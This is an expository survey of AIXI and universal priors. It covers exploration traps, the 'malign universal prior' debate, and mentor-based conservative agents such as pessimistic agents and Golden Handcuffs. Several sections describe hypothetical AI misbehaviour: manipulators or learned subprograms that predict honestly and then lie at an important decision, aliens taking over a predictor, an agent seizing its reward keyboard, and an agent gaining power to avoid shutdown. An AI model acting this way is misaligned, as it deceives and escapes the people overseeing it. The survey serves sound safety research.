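In 2010, Markus Müller tried to avoid choosing a reference machine. He supposed that universal machines simulate one another at random, with shorter translations more likely, and looked for a stable long-run distribution over machines, but no such distribution exists. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) puts a prior over the machines, but proves that if this prior includes all universal Turing machines, the resulting class of predictors is equivalent to the one Solomonoff's method already gives. Averaging over machines therefore replaces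 the choice of machine with a choice of weights. The paper concludes that any class of machines with desirable properties can't allow arbitrary weights.

Even a prior built on a natural universal Turing machine would not make AIXI explore enough. Laurent Orseau proved that under every universal prior, there is some computable environment where AIXI eventually settles for half the reward it could be getting. He calls this the good enough effect, because the agent decides that its present strategy is good enough and that exploring further is not worth the expected loss. If the environment later changes in a way that only exploration would reveal, the agent never finds out. Orseau's result holds whether or not philosophers can justify a single universal prior, and whether or not simulated agents could capture the predictions of even a standard one, as others argue.

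Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give an example with a reasonable-looking prior. A safe action always gives a reward of 1/2. A risky action gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, and the agent's prior assigns a 50% chance that this time never comes. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9.

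At the start, trying the risky action once and returning to the safe one if it fails is worth 0.5875, so the agent should explore. But if it tries again at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes about 99% sure that the change will never come. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.455, less than the 0.5 from the safe action, so the agent never tries again. If the change comes at step 150, the agent will keep getting half the reward it could.

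### Adding exploration

One remedy is to make the agent explore more than it would if it only maximized expected reward. A Thompson sampling agent draws an environment from its posterior, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then draws again. In the lever example with ε = 0.1, one draw in eleven comes from the ordinary mixture, where the right lever is better and carries no punishment. The agent therefore tries the right lever after about eleven draws on average. If ε were one in a million, it would need about a million draws, so the prior still determines how long the error lasts.

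*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) proves that the expected gap between a Thompson sampling agent's value and the best possible value shrinks to zero in any environment with positive prior weight. The agent Inq, from *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019), explores more often when it expects to learn more. If its planning horizon is bounded, Inq has the stronger guarantee that its gap shrinks to zero with probability one in every computable environment.

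These guarantees compare the agent with the best it could do from its current position, so an agent in a trap where every action gives zero reward counts as optimal. Leike describes a pair of environments with two actions. In one environment, the first action leads to zero reward forever and the second to full reward forever. In the other, the actions are swapped. Whichever action the agent tries first, it gets zero reward forever in one of the two environments. Thompson sampling keeps the total loss small relative to the time elapsed only if the agent can recover from its mistakes.

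### The price of exploring enough

Cohen and colleagues prove that the danger extends to any agent guaranteed to become optimal in every computable environment, assuming the true environment offers no way to earn near-maximal reward forever. For any given event, such an agent will, with probability one, either cause it or lose the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", their term for being so restricted that it can no longer destroy itself.

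The proof supposes that the agent stops trying some sequence of actions after a finite number of attempts. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen but would give full reward forever after one more attempt. An agent that never makes that attempt gets less reward than it could in that environment, which contradicts the guarantee. The agent must therefore try every computable sequence of actions infinitely often. If a sequence has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the chance of surviving 500 attempts is about 0.7%, and it approaches zero as the attempts continue.

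One of the three wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, so he could never rule out that he was missing something wonderful, whereas an agent with the guarantee would have to jump to find out.

The theorem covers any event that would show up in the agent's history of actions and observations, so the same reasoning applies to harm to people. It puts no limit on how long the event takes to happen, and an agent might do useful work for a very long time first. But there is also no limit on how long the agent takes to behave optimally. The result applies to both Thompson sampling and Inq, which try everything even if the assumption about near-maximal reward fails.

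Much of reinforcement learning avoids the problem by assuming that an agent can always return to any earlier state. In that setting, a Bayesian agent becomes optimal regardless of the weights in its prior, provided its planning horizon keeps growing. But a prior restricted to such environments assigns zero probability to irreversible harm, which is what a safety guarantee most needs to cover.

Cohen and colleagues think AIXI's decision to stop exploring looks reasonable in this light. But whether it stops before or after a disaster depends on its prior, and under the dogmatic prior it can also stop before it has learned anything useful. Their proposal leaves the exploring to a mentor.

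### Agents that predict themselves

Recent theory has not settled the problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* accepts that the choice of UTM can make AIXI dogmatic, and it recommends Thompson sampling for the standard agent. The paper's own agents predict a universe that includes themselves, and they treat their actions as evidence about the rest of that universe. The paper proves that every universal prior over such universes makes an agent's actions informative about its surroundings, whichever UTM is used, because a universe whose parts share code has a shorter program.

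This link can make dogmatism worse. For example, an agent with a settled habit might take any departure from it as a sign that it lives in a bad universe, even if no hypothesis punishes the departure directly. The work's main convergence theorem does not rule this out, because it guarantees only that each agent comes close to acting optimally by its own beliefs, which a dogmatic agent already does.

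The work leaves adapting Thompson sampling to these agents for future research. An adapted version that still guaranteed optimal behaviour in every computable universe would presumably have to try destructive actions too.

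## The argument that the universal prior is malign

Leike and Hutter's bad priors depend on a universal Turing machine designed to cause trouble. In a 2016 blog post, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that an ordinary universal prior may be malign as well, because some of its hypotheses contain intelligent beings who could manipulate its predictions. His argument concerns Solomonoff induction, the method of predicting a sequence with a universal prior, so it would apply even to a system that only answers questions. Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, and the evidence on both sides consists of reasoning and rough estimates rather than experiments.

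### The argument step by step

Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) gives a detailed account of the argument, which runs as follows:

1. The universal prior weights programs by their length alone, however long they take to run.
2. Some short programs simulate whole universes, and intelligent beings evolve in some of these.
3. Some of the beings discover that their physics is very simple. They infer that their universe is a hypothesis with substantial weight in universal priors that people elsewhere might use.
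4. They work out what those people would want to predict, and which of the predictions would affect something they care about.
5. They arrange the part of their universe that the program reads out as its output, so that it matches the data those people have already seen.
6. When an important decision depends on the next prediction, they change the output to get the decision they prefer.

Xu estimates the length of such a program using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. Programmers competing to write the shortest version have needed 6 to 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu allows 8 bytes for a starting pattern that could give rise to intelligent life and 2 bytes for a rule that reads one cell at regular intervals. The total is about 16 bytes, or 128 bits, though he considers anything from 10 to 1,000 bytes reasonable. The 8 bytes are a guess, since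 nobody knows of such a pattern.

As an example of the last step, Xu imagines people who use the predictor to decide which program to write and run next. Beings who controlled the predictor's answer could choose a program that brings them into our world.

One objection is that a program that predicts correctly for a long time and then lies must be longer than one that stays correct, because it has to specify when to switch. Xu replies that the program contains only the laws and starting state of a universe, and the beings who evolve there decide when to lie.

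Another objection is that different civilisations would want different things, so their efforts would cancel out. But a program's weight falls exponentially with its length, so a single simple universe may have most of the influence on any given prediction. Even a hundred equally influential civilisations could avoid cancelling each other out if each had a 1% probability of trying to influence the prediction.

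### Counting the bits

The danger depends on how much weight these hypotheses have compared with the intended one. Suppose the predictor has to predict the images from a camera. The intended hypothesis simulates our universe and reads out what the camera records. The laws of physics may have a short description, but the program also has to specify where the camera is, which could take many more bits. The beings' program also has to specify a universe and a place to read from, but the beings can pick a place that is easy to describe and make the right data appear there.

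A program that predicts our data by simulating another universe could be shorter than one that predicts the data directly. Xu compares this to a version of Python in which programmers have to type every letter ten times, except inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write almost any program in this language is to put ordinary Python code in quotation marks and pass it to a built-in command that runs it.

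The beings can't tell which predictor will use their output, so they have to spread their effort over many possible targets. If our camera gets a 2⁻ᵏ share of that effort, their hypothesis is penalized as much as if its program were k bits longer. But they can ignore most targets. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a universal Turing machine on which the beings' own universe has an especially short program, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Concentrating on these targets would save the beings 30 to 40 bits. This saving, often called the anthropic update, comes from taking into account that somebody is feeding the data to a particular universal prior, which the direct hypothesis doesn't do.

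The numbers in this table are invented to show how the count works:

| Bits needed for | Direct hypothesis | Hypothesis with manipulators |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting state of a universe | 500 | 500 |
| Where to read the output | 1,000 | 600 |
| Which predictor to target | 0 | 350 |
| A 1% chance that the beings try at all | 0 | 7 |
| Total | 1,500 | 1,457 |

The manipulators' hypothesis is 43 bits shorter than the direct hypothesis, so it gets about nine trillion times as much weight. If targeting took 450 bits instead of 350, the direct hypothesis would be 57 bits shorter and the manipulators would have almost no influence. Nobody can calculate the actual bit counts well enough to say which hypothesis is shorter.

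The bound on log loss from Sterkenburg's article still holds even if the manipulators win, but it offers little protection. In this example it limits the predictor's total excess loss over the direct hypothesis to 1,500 bits. Suppose only these two hypotheses still fit the data when the beings lie. The predictor then gives the true outcome a probability of about 2⁻⁴³ and loses 43 bits, well within the bound. The true outcome rules out the manipulators' hypothesis, but one false prediction may be enough for the beings to achieve their aim.

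Critics also point out that with enough data, Solomonoff induction predicts as well as the best program in any computable world, so manipulators who keep using their influence eventually lose it. The guarantee includes no figure for how much data is enough. It also doesn't cover a world where people act on the predictions, because Solomonoff induction is incomputable and a world that depends on its output is generally incomputable too.

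### Whether the beings could control the output

Michael Cohen's *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"* (2021) objects that the beings couldn't know how to change the output. He describes a machine that simulates their universe on its work tapes and writes its predictions on a separate output tape. Nothing on the output tape affects the work tapes, so the beings never see the output. Even if they knew everything else about a small machine, they might still face 80 unknown output instructions with three equally likely options each, or 127 bits of uncertainty. For every machine that writes a 1 at some point, an equally simple one writes a 0. A place that looks special to the beings is therefore no more likely than any other to affect the output, and they wouldn't know which bit they were sending.

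Christiano replied that the beings don't need to know. They could ignore the output rules that nobody could control and try to influence many of the others at once. For example, they could build a quadrillion cameras, arrange star-sized clumps of matter in a pattern, or encode the data in the most energetic events in their universe. He arbitrarily supposed that one output rule in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ reads a particular ordinary camera and one in 2⁶⁰⁰ reads the most energetic events, hence the 1,000 and 600 in the table. With those numbers, the beings' ignorance would matter less than the difficulty of describing one arbitrary camera.

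Cohen also doubts that the beings would lie. If they believe that somebody is simulating them because their output has been accurate, a false prediction could end their world. A few enthusiasts might accept that risk, but the others would have to let them make large changes to their civilisation.

Cohen's other objection is that a program could make the anthropic update directly, predicting from the data that people might feed to a universal prior before an important decision. Such a program would have the manipulators' advantage without containing anyone who wants to lie. In the table, it would beat them if it took fewer than 1,457 bits. Christiano expects that writing the update directly would take extra bits, while Cohen expects that a universe whose inhabitants carry it out would need at least as many. Cohen accepts that intuitions can reasonably differ.

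### Whether they could understand the predictor

*Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (2024), by the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, describes a different gap in the argument. The universal prior is incomputable, so the beings, who live inside a computable program, can't calculate its predictions or fully simulate anyone who uses it. At best they can study computable approximations, which present two difficulties.

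If an approximation runs the beings' own program among others, the beings must simulate themselves in order to simulate its users. Their simulation always runs more slowly than their own universe, so it reaches the moment when the program reads their output long after that moment has passed for them. Practical predictors would also favour fast programs, and a program that simulates a whole universe before producing any output is extremely slow. The beings could not calculate what the universal prior predicts, even though they could influence it. They could calculate the predictions of a faster method, but they would have no influence over those predictions.

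Defenders answer that people often influence a process without being able to reproduce it. An expert on a government panel can guess how officials will choose among the experts without building a copy of the government. The beings could also simulate a universe up to the moment when someone first consults the predictor, since they would know what data she is about to enter. For later consultations, they could consider every possible answer to the earlier ones, with a penalty of one bit for each bit of answer. The post leaves open whether the beings could understand a predictor well enough to manipulate it without being able to run it, and argues that the whole dispute depends on this.

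Some people accept the argument but think it matters little. On one rough estimate, describing our universe might take a few hundred bits, while picking out one person's observations could take 100 million bits. If only one person ever consults the predictor, "the person who consults it" identifies her with very few bits, and the manipulators win easily. If everyone like her consults it, this description no longer helps pick her out, and the manipulators' advantage disappears. But the first person to use the predictor for a momentous decision is easy to describe even if many others use it later.

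On this view the universal prior is malign, but the result is only of theoretical interest, because nobody has an incomputable predictor and practical methods give no weight to programs they can't run.

### Simulations without a universal prior

David Matolcsi thinks the universal prior makes the argument harder to follow than necessary. His post *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) describes a superintelligent Oracle that always makes its best honest prediction. People ask it how likely their President is to approve, ten years later, of going to war with an alien civilisation or of giving in to its demands.

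The Oracle calculates that humans would win the war. But it also reasons that it is probably in a simulation, because other civilisations could simulate an Oracle at a moment like this with little computation, perhaps millions of times for every real one. The simulators probably want to influence real Oracles that reason the same way. The Oracle estimates that most civilisations have values closer to the aliens' than to ours. It therefore expects the simulators to show it a satisfied President if people give in and a dissatisfied one if they fight, and it predicts those outcomes.

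Matolcsi finds two mistakes in how people used the Oracle. First, the Oracle has different evidence from the people it advises. A simulation designed to fool an Oracle needn't include a farmer in the border region, so the farmer has less reason than the Oracle to think he is simulated. Second, people asked for a probability when they should also have considered how much depends on each case. Suppose there are a million simulated cases for every real one, but a real decision affects a billion times as many resources as a simulated one. The chance that the Oracle's situation is real is about one in a million, yet the real case accounts for 99.9% of what is at stake.

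An infinite universe may contain infinitely many real and simulated Oracles, so comparing their numbers makes no sense. The universal prior solves this by giving more weight to cases with shorter descriptions. A single simulation in an easily described place can then outweigh millions of ordinary ones. Matolcsi's version of the argument is simpler but needs a reason to expect many simulations, while Christiano's needs only a few with short descriptions. Matolcsi expects neither version to matter in practice for some time, because a truthful Oracle would be hard to build and dangerous to follow for more ordinary reasons.

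In her review of Xu's post, Vanessa Kosoy agrees that the details of Solomonoff induction aren't essential to the attack. In her view, the attack needs an agent that prefers simple explanations, states its hypotheses in terms of its own observations, and can reason about which civilisations are likely to exist. Any powerful agent has to prefer simple explanations, and she considers it unsafe to rely on the agent being too weak to reason about other civilisations. She therefore thinks a solid defence probably has to change the form of the hypotheses.

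### A sceptic who partly changed his mind

Cole Wyeth used to think that a universal prior couldn't be wrong in this way. He reasoned that if the prior gave a high probability to being in a simulation, people should too, so nobody was being attacked. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) explains why he now takes the argument more seriously.

Solomonoff induction doesn't assume that a machine inside the world is making the predictions. Its prior allows the data to come from the middle of a star or a random cloud of dust, so the direct hypothesis needs bits to specify that the data come from a sensor on a robot. People already know this, so the hypothesis shouldn't lose weight for specifying it. A hypothesis in which a civilisation in another universe simulates only decision makers needs few extra bits for this, because the civilisation's choice of what to simulate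 already implies most of it. Wyeth thinks the comparison depends on whether describing the other universe takes more bits than this saves, and he doesn't know whether it does.

He still has several reservations:

- The other universe has to be simple, yet produce intelligent life without having it written into the program.
- Life has to arise fairly early, because specifying a very late time might take too many bits.
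- The inhabitants have to care a great deal about influencing other universes and have enough computing power to simulate them.
- If several civilisations try this, they may have to coordinate, although they can't easily reason about one another.
- Our universe has to be computable and preferably simple, and our predictor has to be able to reason about theirs, at least approximately.

Even if all this holds, he expects the manipulators' advantage to be modest and to shrink over time. Their hypothesis also has to specify when they intervene, and few moments have short descriptions. For example, there are fewer than 2²⁰ descriptions under 20 bits long, so in a history of 2⁴⁰ steps, fewer than one step in a million can have a description that short. As the predictor passes these moments and nothing strange happens, it learns that it probably isn't in such a simulation.

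Wyeth says this could take many years, and the predictor would be most vulnerable at important moments, which tend to have short descriptions. The software engineer Wei Dai suggested that the manipulators could also keep their weight by stopping each simulation soon after intervening and using the computing power to start a new one that matches our history up to the present. Wyeth's best guess is that the universal prior isn't malign in practice, and he is unsure whether the question is relevant to AI alignment.

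### Predictors that a computer could run

A reader of Wyeth's post suggested studying a simpler predictor that considers only programs up to a certain length and stops any that run too long. A computer could run this predictor, given enough time. Its log loss has a similar bound, but only relative to programs within those limits. A tight enough time limit excludes any program that has to simulate a universe until intelligent life evolves.

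But the same limit probably excludes the direct hypothesis too, because simulating our universe takes an enormous amount of computation. The predictor would then have to rely on faster approximations, as scientists usually do. The reader accepted this because the error bound still holds. Another reader objected that one of the approximations might be a general reasoner with its own prior and goals. It could predict accurately until a decision that mattered and then make a false prediction, as the simulated civilisations would.

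The defender's reply that the bound covers every prediction the system ever makes doesn't answer the objection. If the best honest program is 1,500 bits long, the bound still allows a single mistake that adds 43 bits of loss, just as it did for Solomonoff induction. The time limit can exclude a simulated civilisation but not an efficient program with bad goals.

A limited predictor can also be more sensitive to the choice of universal Turing machine than the ideal predictor that Leike and Hutter describe. Neth argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) that the two standard defences of the universal prior conflict. One is that the choice of machine matters little in the long run, and the other is that computable approximations exist. Universal priors based on different machines converge as data accumulate, but their computable approximations don't always converge. Evidence that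 one approximation behaves well is therefore only weak evidence that another will.

Christiano has made a similar argument about neural networks, whose training also favours some solutions over others. Sceptics consider this a separate problem. They argue that a simulated civilisation gains influence because its program can use unlimited computing power, whereas training might produce a network with goals because pursuing goals is a useful way to solve problems. If they are right, researchers would learn little about one problem by solving the other.

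### Penalising slow programs

The most direct remedy is a speed prior, which penalizes programs for running time as well as length. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed one in 2002, and *Learning Universal Predictors* lists it among the approximations to Solomonoff induction. In the version Xu describes, the penalty is the logarithm of the running time, so each doubling of the running time adds one bit.

In the earlier table, the manipulators' hypothesis was 43 bits shorter than the direct hypothesis. If it took a trillion times as long to run, it would lose 40 of those bits and have only about eight times as much weight as the direct hypothesis. If it took a quadrillion times as long, it would lose 50 bits and end up with a 7-bit disadvantage. The true ratio of running times might be far larger, because the program has to simulate a civilisation from its origins and that civilisation then has to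 simulate us.

Jessica Taylor, a researcher who discussed these problems with Christiano, doubts that a speed prior is enough. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* points out that a hypothesis doesn't have to simulate the other universe in full. It could reason abstractly about the probability that someone is manipulating Earth, as people do when they discuss this argument, and such a program might be both short and fast. A reader wondered how the program could know what the manipulators would output without simulating them. This is the problem nostalgebraist identified, that understanding a process is different from running it, and nobody has solved it here either.

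Slow computation can also return indirectly, inside a fast program. Such a program may work by searching for another program, and the search can end sooner if it accepts a slower result, a point Xu credits to the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger. The program it finds could then use the extra time to pursue its own goals, even though the program as a whole is fast.

Christiano suggested that a much harsher penalty might work. A neural network that never reuses its parameters needs new ones for each step of computation, and training has to set all of them correctly. Taylor reports Christiano's view that such networks are probably benign, and suggests looking for a similar argument about networks that do reuse parameters, as many practical designs do.

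### Telling the predictor where it is

Another approach is to give the direct hypothesis the information it lacks. Kosoy suggests letting the agent refer to its own source code using almost no bits, so that "the place in the universe where this code is running" becomes a short description. If this reduced the bits needed to locate the camera from 1,000 to 300, the direct hypothesis would take 800 bits in total, and the manipulators would need to save more than 650 bits to match it.

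Taylor describes how alien civilisations could run many copies of the predictor's code and feed them the data they expect us to enter, followed by a message that would help them take over our system. If there are a million such copies for every real predictor, a predictor with no evidence about which one it is will predict the aliens' message.

Even if designers made a predictor ignore all simulations, it would still have to allow for the aliens using real planets instead. Taylor imagines them turning some of the planets in their galaxies into zoos that resemble Earth, with hidden nanobots to influence what people there do.

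It could instead give more weight to places where its predictions affect more of the universe, as Matolcsi's expected values do. By this measure, one real Earth might outweigh a million zoos. But the designers would have to decide in advance which parts of the universe matter. If they overvalued some useless region of space, the aliens could give their zoos control of it and regain their influence. Taylor and Christiano were both pessimistic about getting this measure right before the system has learned anything about the universe.

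Kosoy replied to Taylor that an agent with the correct utility function would do this weighting by itself. But it would have to learn that function by observing a person, and anyone who could manipulate its predictions about that person could also manipulate what it learned. Kosoy suggested that the agent should give little weight to times when its hypotheses disagree about what the person will do. It would then learn only the person's short-term goals. Taylor considered this a decent approach if designers are satisfied with such limited goals and use the resulting system to build more capable ones.

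Another remedy, which Xu discusses, is to choose the universal Turing machine at random, for instance using precise details of our history. Other civilisations would find it hard to predict which machine we chose, so they couldn't concentrate on the universal priors that favour them. This would remove the 20 to 30 bits that Xu attributes to the choice of machine. But it works only if those details are hard to simulate and the civilisations don't pool their efforts.

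A system could also stop and consult a person when its hypotheses conflict, as one reader of Xu's post proposed. Kosoy objects that some hypotheses will always disagree slightly, so a system that stopped at every disagreement would never act. If it ignored disagreement below some threshold, it would go ahead whenever the malign hypotheses had nearly all the weight, which is when it would most need to ask.

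## Pessimistic agents with a mentor

A mentor can do some of an agent's exploring, which helps because an agent can stay stuck with a bad prior if it explores too little and be destroyed if it explores too much. The agent still needs a reason to let the mentor try new things, and in two designs that reason comes from the prior. In both, the agent keeps assigning some probability to a world where an event that has never happened would be followed by the worst possible reward.

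### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe a Bayesian agent with a list of world models and a number β, between 0 and 1, that sets how pessimistic it is. At each step the agent ranks the models by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones, stopping once their total probability exceeds β. It then chooses the policy whose worst-case performance across those models is best.

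Suppose an agent has three models and two possible actions, with these (invented) values:

| | Model 1 (70%) | Model 2 (26%) | Model 3 (4%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New shortcut | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Familiar route | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 |

An ordinary Bayesian agent would take the shortcut, which is worth 0.66 on average, compared with 0.55 for the familiar route. With β at 95%, the pessimistic agent keeps the first two models. The shortcut's worst case is then 0.1 and the familiar route's is 0.5, so the agent takes the familiar route. With β at 97%, it keeps all three models. Every action then has a worst case of 0, so the agent hands control to the mentor.

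The agent also asks for help in less extreme cases. It draws one world model and one model of the mentor from its posteriors and calculates the value that mentor would achieve in that world. If this exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the agent lets the mentor act.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of asking the mentor falls to zero over time and that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor. Both results assume realizability, meaning that the agent's world models include the true world and its mentor models include the mentor's true policy. The agent can also outperform its mentor. If the mentor chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads gives a reward of 1 while tails gives 1/2, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time at any level of pessimism.

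### Why the agent respects precedent

The safety theorem concerns any event E that a program can recognise from the agent's history within certain limits on time and memory. If w is the prior weight of the true world, then

P(the agent is never the first to cause E) ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

The constant c comes from a second world model that behaves exactly like the true world until E happens and gives a reward of 0 forever after. Its prior weight is c times that of the true world. The two predict the same data until E happens, so the ratio of their weights stays at c until then.

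The tie keeps this agent from dismissing a danger, whereas similar ties kept the robots in earlier sections from correcting their mistakes. As long as the agent keeps the twin among its models, causing E has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor. The agent can drop the twin only if the true world's posterior weight falls far below its prior weight, which the floor on the posterior described in the first section makes unlikely.

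This can require extreme pessimism. Suppose the true world has a prior weight of one in a thousand, and its twin has a thousandth of that. For the bound to reach 99%, β must be at least 99.999999%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while first, so that the agent starts with more weight on the true world. If this raised the weight to one half, β could drop to 99.9995%. It could not drop much further, because watching the mentor does not change c unless the mentor causes E.

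Designers can use this theorem without defining the catastrophe, as long as they have an upper limit on how hard it is to recognise and a mentor who won't cause it. But the theorem covers only what an action brings about immediately. Taking an action that will probably cause the catastrophe next year is itself an event, though it may be much harder to recognise. Cohen makes this point in a forum summary of the work, also titled *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020).

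There he also doubts whether the agent would be useful at a level of pessimism people could trust. Rohin Shah, who reviewed the design for a newsletter on alignment research, worried that such an agent might always defer to the mentor. The theorems rule this out in the limit for any β below 1, but they don't bound how long the agent could keep deferring, and a designer couldn't tell a very slow agent from one that never acts.

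Cohen expects that much less pessimism would be enough to prevent at least one kind of disaster. Suppose an agent has two models of its reward. In one, the reward depends on how satisfied its operators are, and in the other it depends on which keys someone presses on a certain keyboard. An ordinary agent that believed mostly in the second model might seize the keyboard. A pessimistic agent that keeps both models would expect a low reward from doing so in the worst case, because the operators would be dissatisfied. This works if β is high enough to include the first model, which may be far more probable than any twin. Cohen offers this as an intuitive argument, not a theorem.

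### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen's *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) gets a similar effect by using an average instead of a worst case. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows rewards as low as −L, for some large L that the designer picks. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has a lot to lose from any new scheme that might lead to −L. A small chance of a huge loss made the hotel-booking robot more willing to ask its user, and here it affects every plan the agent considers.

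At each step t the agent follows these rules:

1. If the best value it can expect is −1 or lower, a mentor takes control. (The scale is such that a steady reward of 1 has value 1, and a steady −L has value −L.)
2. Otherwise, with probability t^(−1/3), it hands control to a randomly chosen mentor for a while, in order to learn.
3. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest expected reward.

The random handovers become rarer, with a probability of 1% at step one million and 0.01% at step one trillion, but they also slowly become longer. If each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by 0.99, a handover at step one million lasts about 230 steps. At that stage the agent has control for about 100 steps between handovers, so mentors act around 70% of the time. By step one trillion, they act about 4% of the time.

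### Stopping complexity

The safety theorem depends on how easy it is to describe a moment in the agent's history. *Universal probability-free prediction* (Vovk and Pavlovic, 2016) introduced the measure the theorem uses, now usually called stopping complexity.

In *Plain stopping time and conditional complexities revisited*, Andreev, Posobin and Shen (2017) explain the idea with directions for a driver on a long road. "Take the 5,000th exit" contains a number, and larger numbers take more bits. "Take the first exit after the first bridge" is the same length however far away the bridge is. "Take the last exit before the bridge" isn't allowed, because she can't see the bridge when she has to turn.

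The stopping complexity of a moment is the length of the shortest program that reads the history from the beginning and halts exactly there, without looking ahead. If a program of K(E) bits can recognise an event E, a program that halts the first time E happens needs only a few bits more. When K(E) is small, that moment therefore has low stopping complexity, even if it comes after a billion steps. Andreev and colleagues show that in any single history, fewer than 2ⁿ moments have a stopping complexity below n bits.

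### Why a new event leads to a handover

A universal prior includes programs made of two parts. The first part simulates a world and produces observations and rewards. The second reads the same history and halts at some point. Until the second part halts, the combined program returns the first part's output. Afterwards, it returns a reward of −L forever.

Any world that fits the data can serve as the first part. The combined programs that turn to −L at a particular moment therefore keep at least a fixed share of the posterior, roughly 2 to the power of minus the stopping complexity, divided by a constant. If P is the agent's probability that rewards will be −L from now on, then

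value ≤ 1 − (L + 1) × P

If P is one in a million and L is two million, the value is no more than −1 and a mentor takes over. The same calculation applies to an action that would make E happen for the first time. If every action has a value of −1 or less, the mentor acts, and otherwise the agent picks an action with a higher value, which can't be one that triggers E. Ebtekar and Cohen conclude that the agent's own optimising policy never triggers E before a mentor does, provided

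L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

The constant C depends on the universal Turing machine that defines the prior, but not on E, L or anything the agent has seen.

This proof does not assume realizability. The prior must be broad enough to include the combined programs, but its support can exclude the true world, and the agent's beliefs can be badly wrong. Even a hypothesis containing manipulators like those Christiano described can serve as the first part of a combined program. The manipulators might still mislead the agent about actions that have precedents, or about new events too complicated for the chosen L. By contrast, Cohen and Hutter's earlier bound depends on w and guarantees nothing if the prior gives the truth no weight.

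The protection weakens as mentors trigger an event more often. If L is a thousand times larger than the theorem requires, the agent can't trigger E itself until mentors have done so about 37 times. This weakening is useful for ordinary actions, which the agent has to learn from its mentors, but it is a drawback if a mentor repeatedly makes the same serious mistake.

The agent hands control to the mentor at any moment that is simple enough to describe, including moments unrelated to danger. For example, "step one million" is a short description, so if L is large enough, the mentor will take control at that step regardless of what is happening.

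### What the protection costs

Two further results do depend on the prior weight w of the true world, and both assume that true rewards are never negative. The first limits how often a mentor has to step in for safety. If γ is the discount factor per step, then

expected number of safety handover steps ≤ L / (1 − γ) × ln(1/w)

Suppose the true world's program is 100 bits long, so that w is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and γ is 0.99. The bound then grows with the complexity of the events that the designer wants to cover:

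| K(E) + C | L needed | Bound on safety handover steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | about 1,000 | 7 million |
| 20 bits | about 1 million | 7 billion |
| 30 bits | about 1 billion | 7 trillion |

At one step per second, 7 billion steps take about 230 years. This is an upper bound, and the real number could be much smaller. Because the bound is finite, safety handovers become a vanishing fraction of all steps if the agent runs forever, but that helps little if the agent is supposed to work for ten years.

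In the middle row, one more bit in the description of the true world adds 73 million steps, while one more bit in the description of E doubles the total. The prior's weight on the true world therefore matters much less than the complexity of the events.

The second result compares the agent with its best mentor. The agent's shortfall at each step is the amount by which that mentor would do better from the agent's current position. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the expected sum of the squared shortfalls over T steps grows no faster than T^(2/3), apart from a logarithmic factor. The average squared shortfall per step therefore shrinks to zero, and the agent eventually comes close to the best mentor or passes it.

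The constants in this bound include L². With the figures from the middle row and a single mentor, the bound exceeds the largest possible shortfall until about 3 × 10⁴³ steps have passed, so it provides no guarantee before then. A working agent might learn much faster, but the theorem doesn't imply that it will.

### The choice of machine again

Changing the universal Turing machine alters K(E) + C by at most a constant number of bits. But L is exponential in K(E) + C, so 10 more bits multiply the required L by about a thousand, and 100 more bits by about 10³⁰. The bound on safety handovers grows by the same factor.

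Golden Handcuffs still improves on AIXI. The dogmatic prior showed that no guarantee of AIXI's performance can hold on every universal machine. With Golden Handcuffs, each universal machine has some finite L that protects against a given event. Random handovers to mentors also let the agent see what happens when a mentor departs from a protected policy. Using the dogmatic machine with ε = 0.1 lowers the prior weight of the true world by about 3.5 bits, which adds only 250 million steps to the 7 billion in the table.

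The designer still has to pick L without knowing C or K(E). Anyone who can write a program that recognises E can use its length as an upper limit on K(E), but the design is meant for disasters that nobody has thought to specify. The program lengths could also be much greater than those in the table. A program of 100 bytes has 800 bits, which would require an L with 241 digits, and recognising an injured person in raw camera data would probably take far more than 100 bytes.

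L would stay manageable if the programming language had a single short command for "someone is injured". But as with Armstrong and Mindermann's reward learner, the designer would have to solve the specification problem first to write that language.

### Harmless novelty, unsafe mentors and successors

Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that the agent doesn't distinguish good surprises from bad ones. If no mentor has cured a disease, and "the disease is cured" has a short enough description, the agent won't cure it either. More capable or more adventurous mentors would let the agent do more, if someone could verify that those mentors are safe.

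The guarantee depends on the mentors, because the theorem no longer protects against E in the same way if a mentor causes it. Even a mentor who would never cause E when acting alone might do so after taking over a situation that the agent and other mentors have created. Similarly, a surgeon who never harms patients in her own operations might harm one if she took over halfway through somebody else's.

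The agent plans as if no mentor will ever take over, which resembles earlier proposals for an agent that ignores its own shutdown button. Such an agent may learn that people scrap it after pressing the button, and try to gain power or win them over so that this no longer reduces its reward. Ebtekar and Cohen expect their design to be more robust, because the trigger is inside the agent and a mentor can shut the agent down if it fails unexpectedly.

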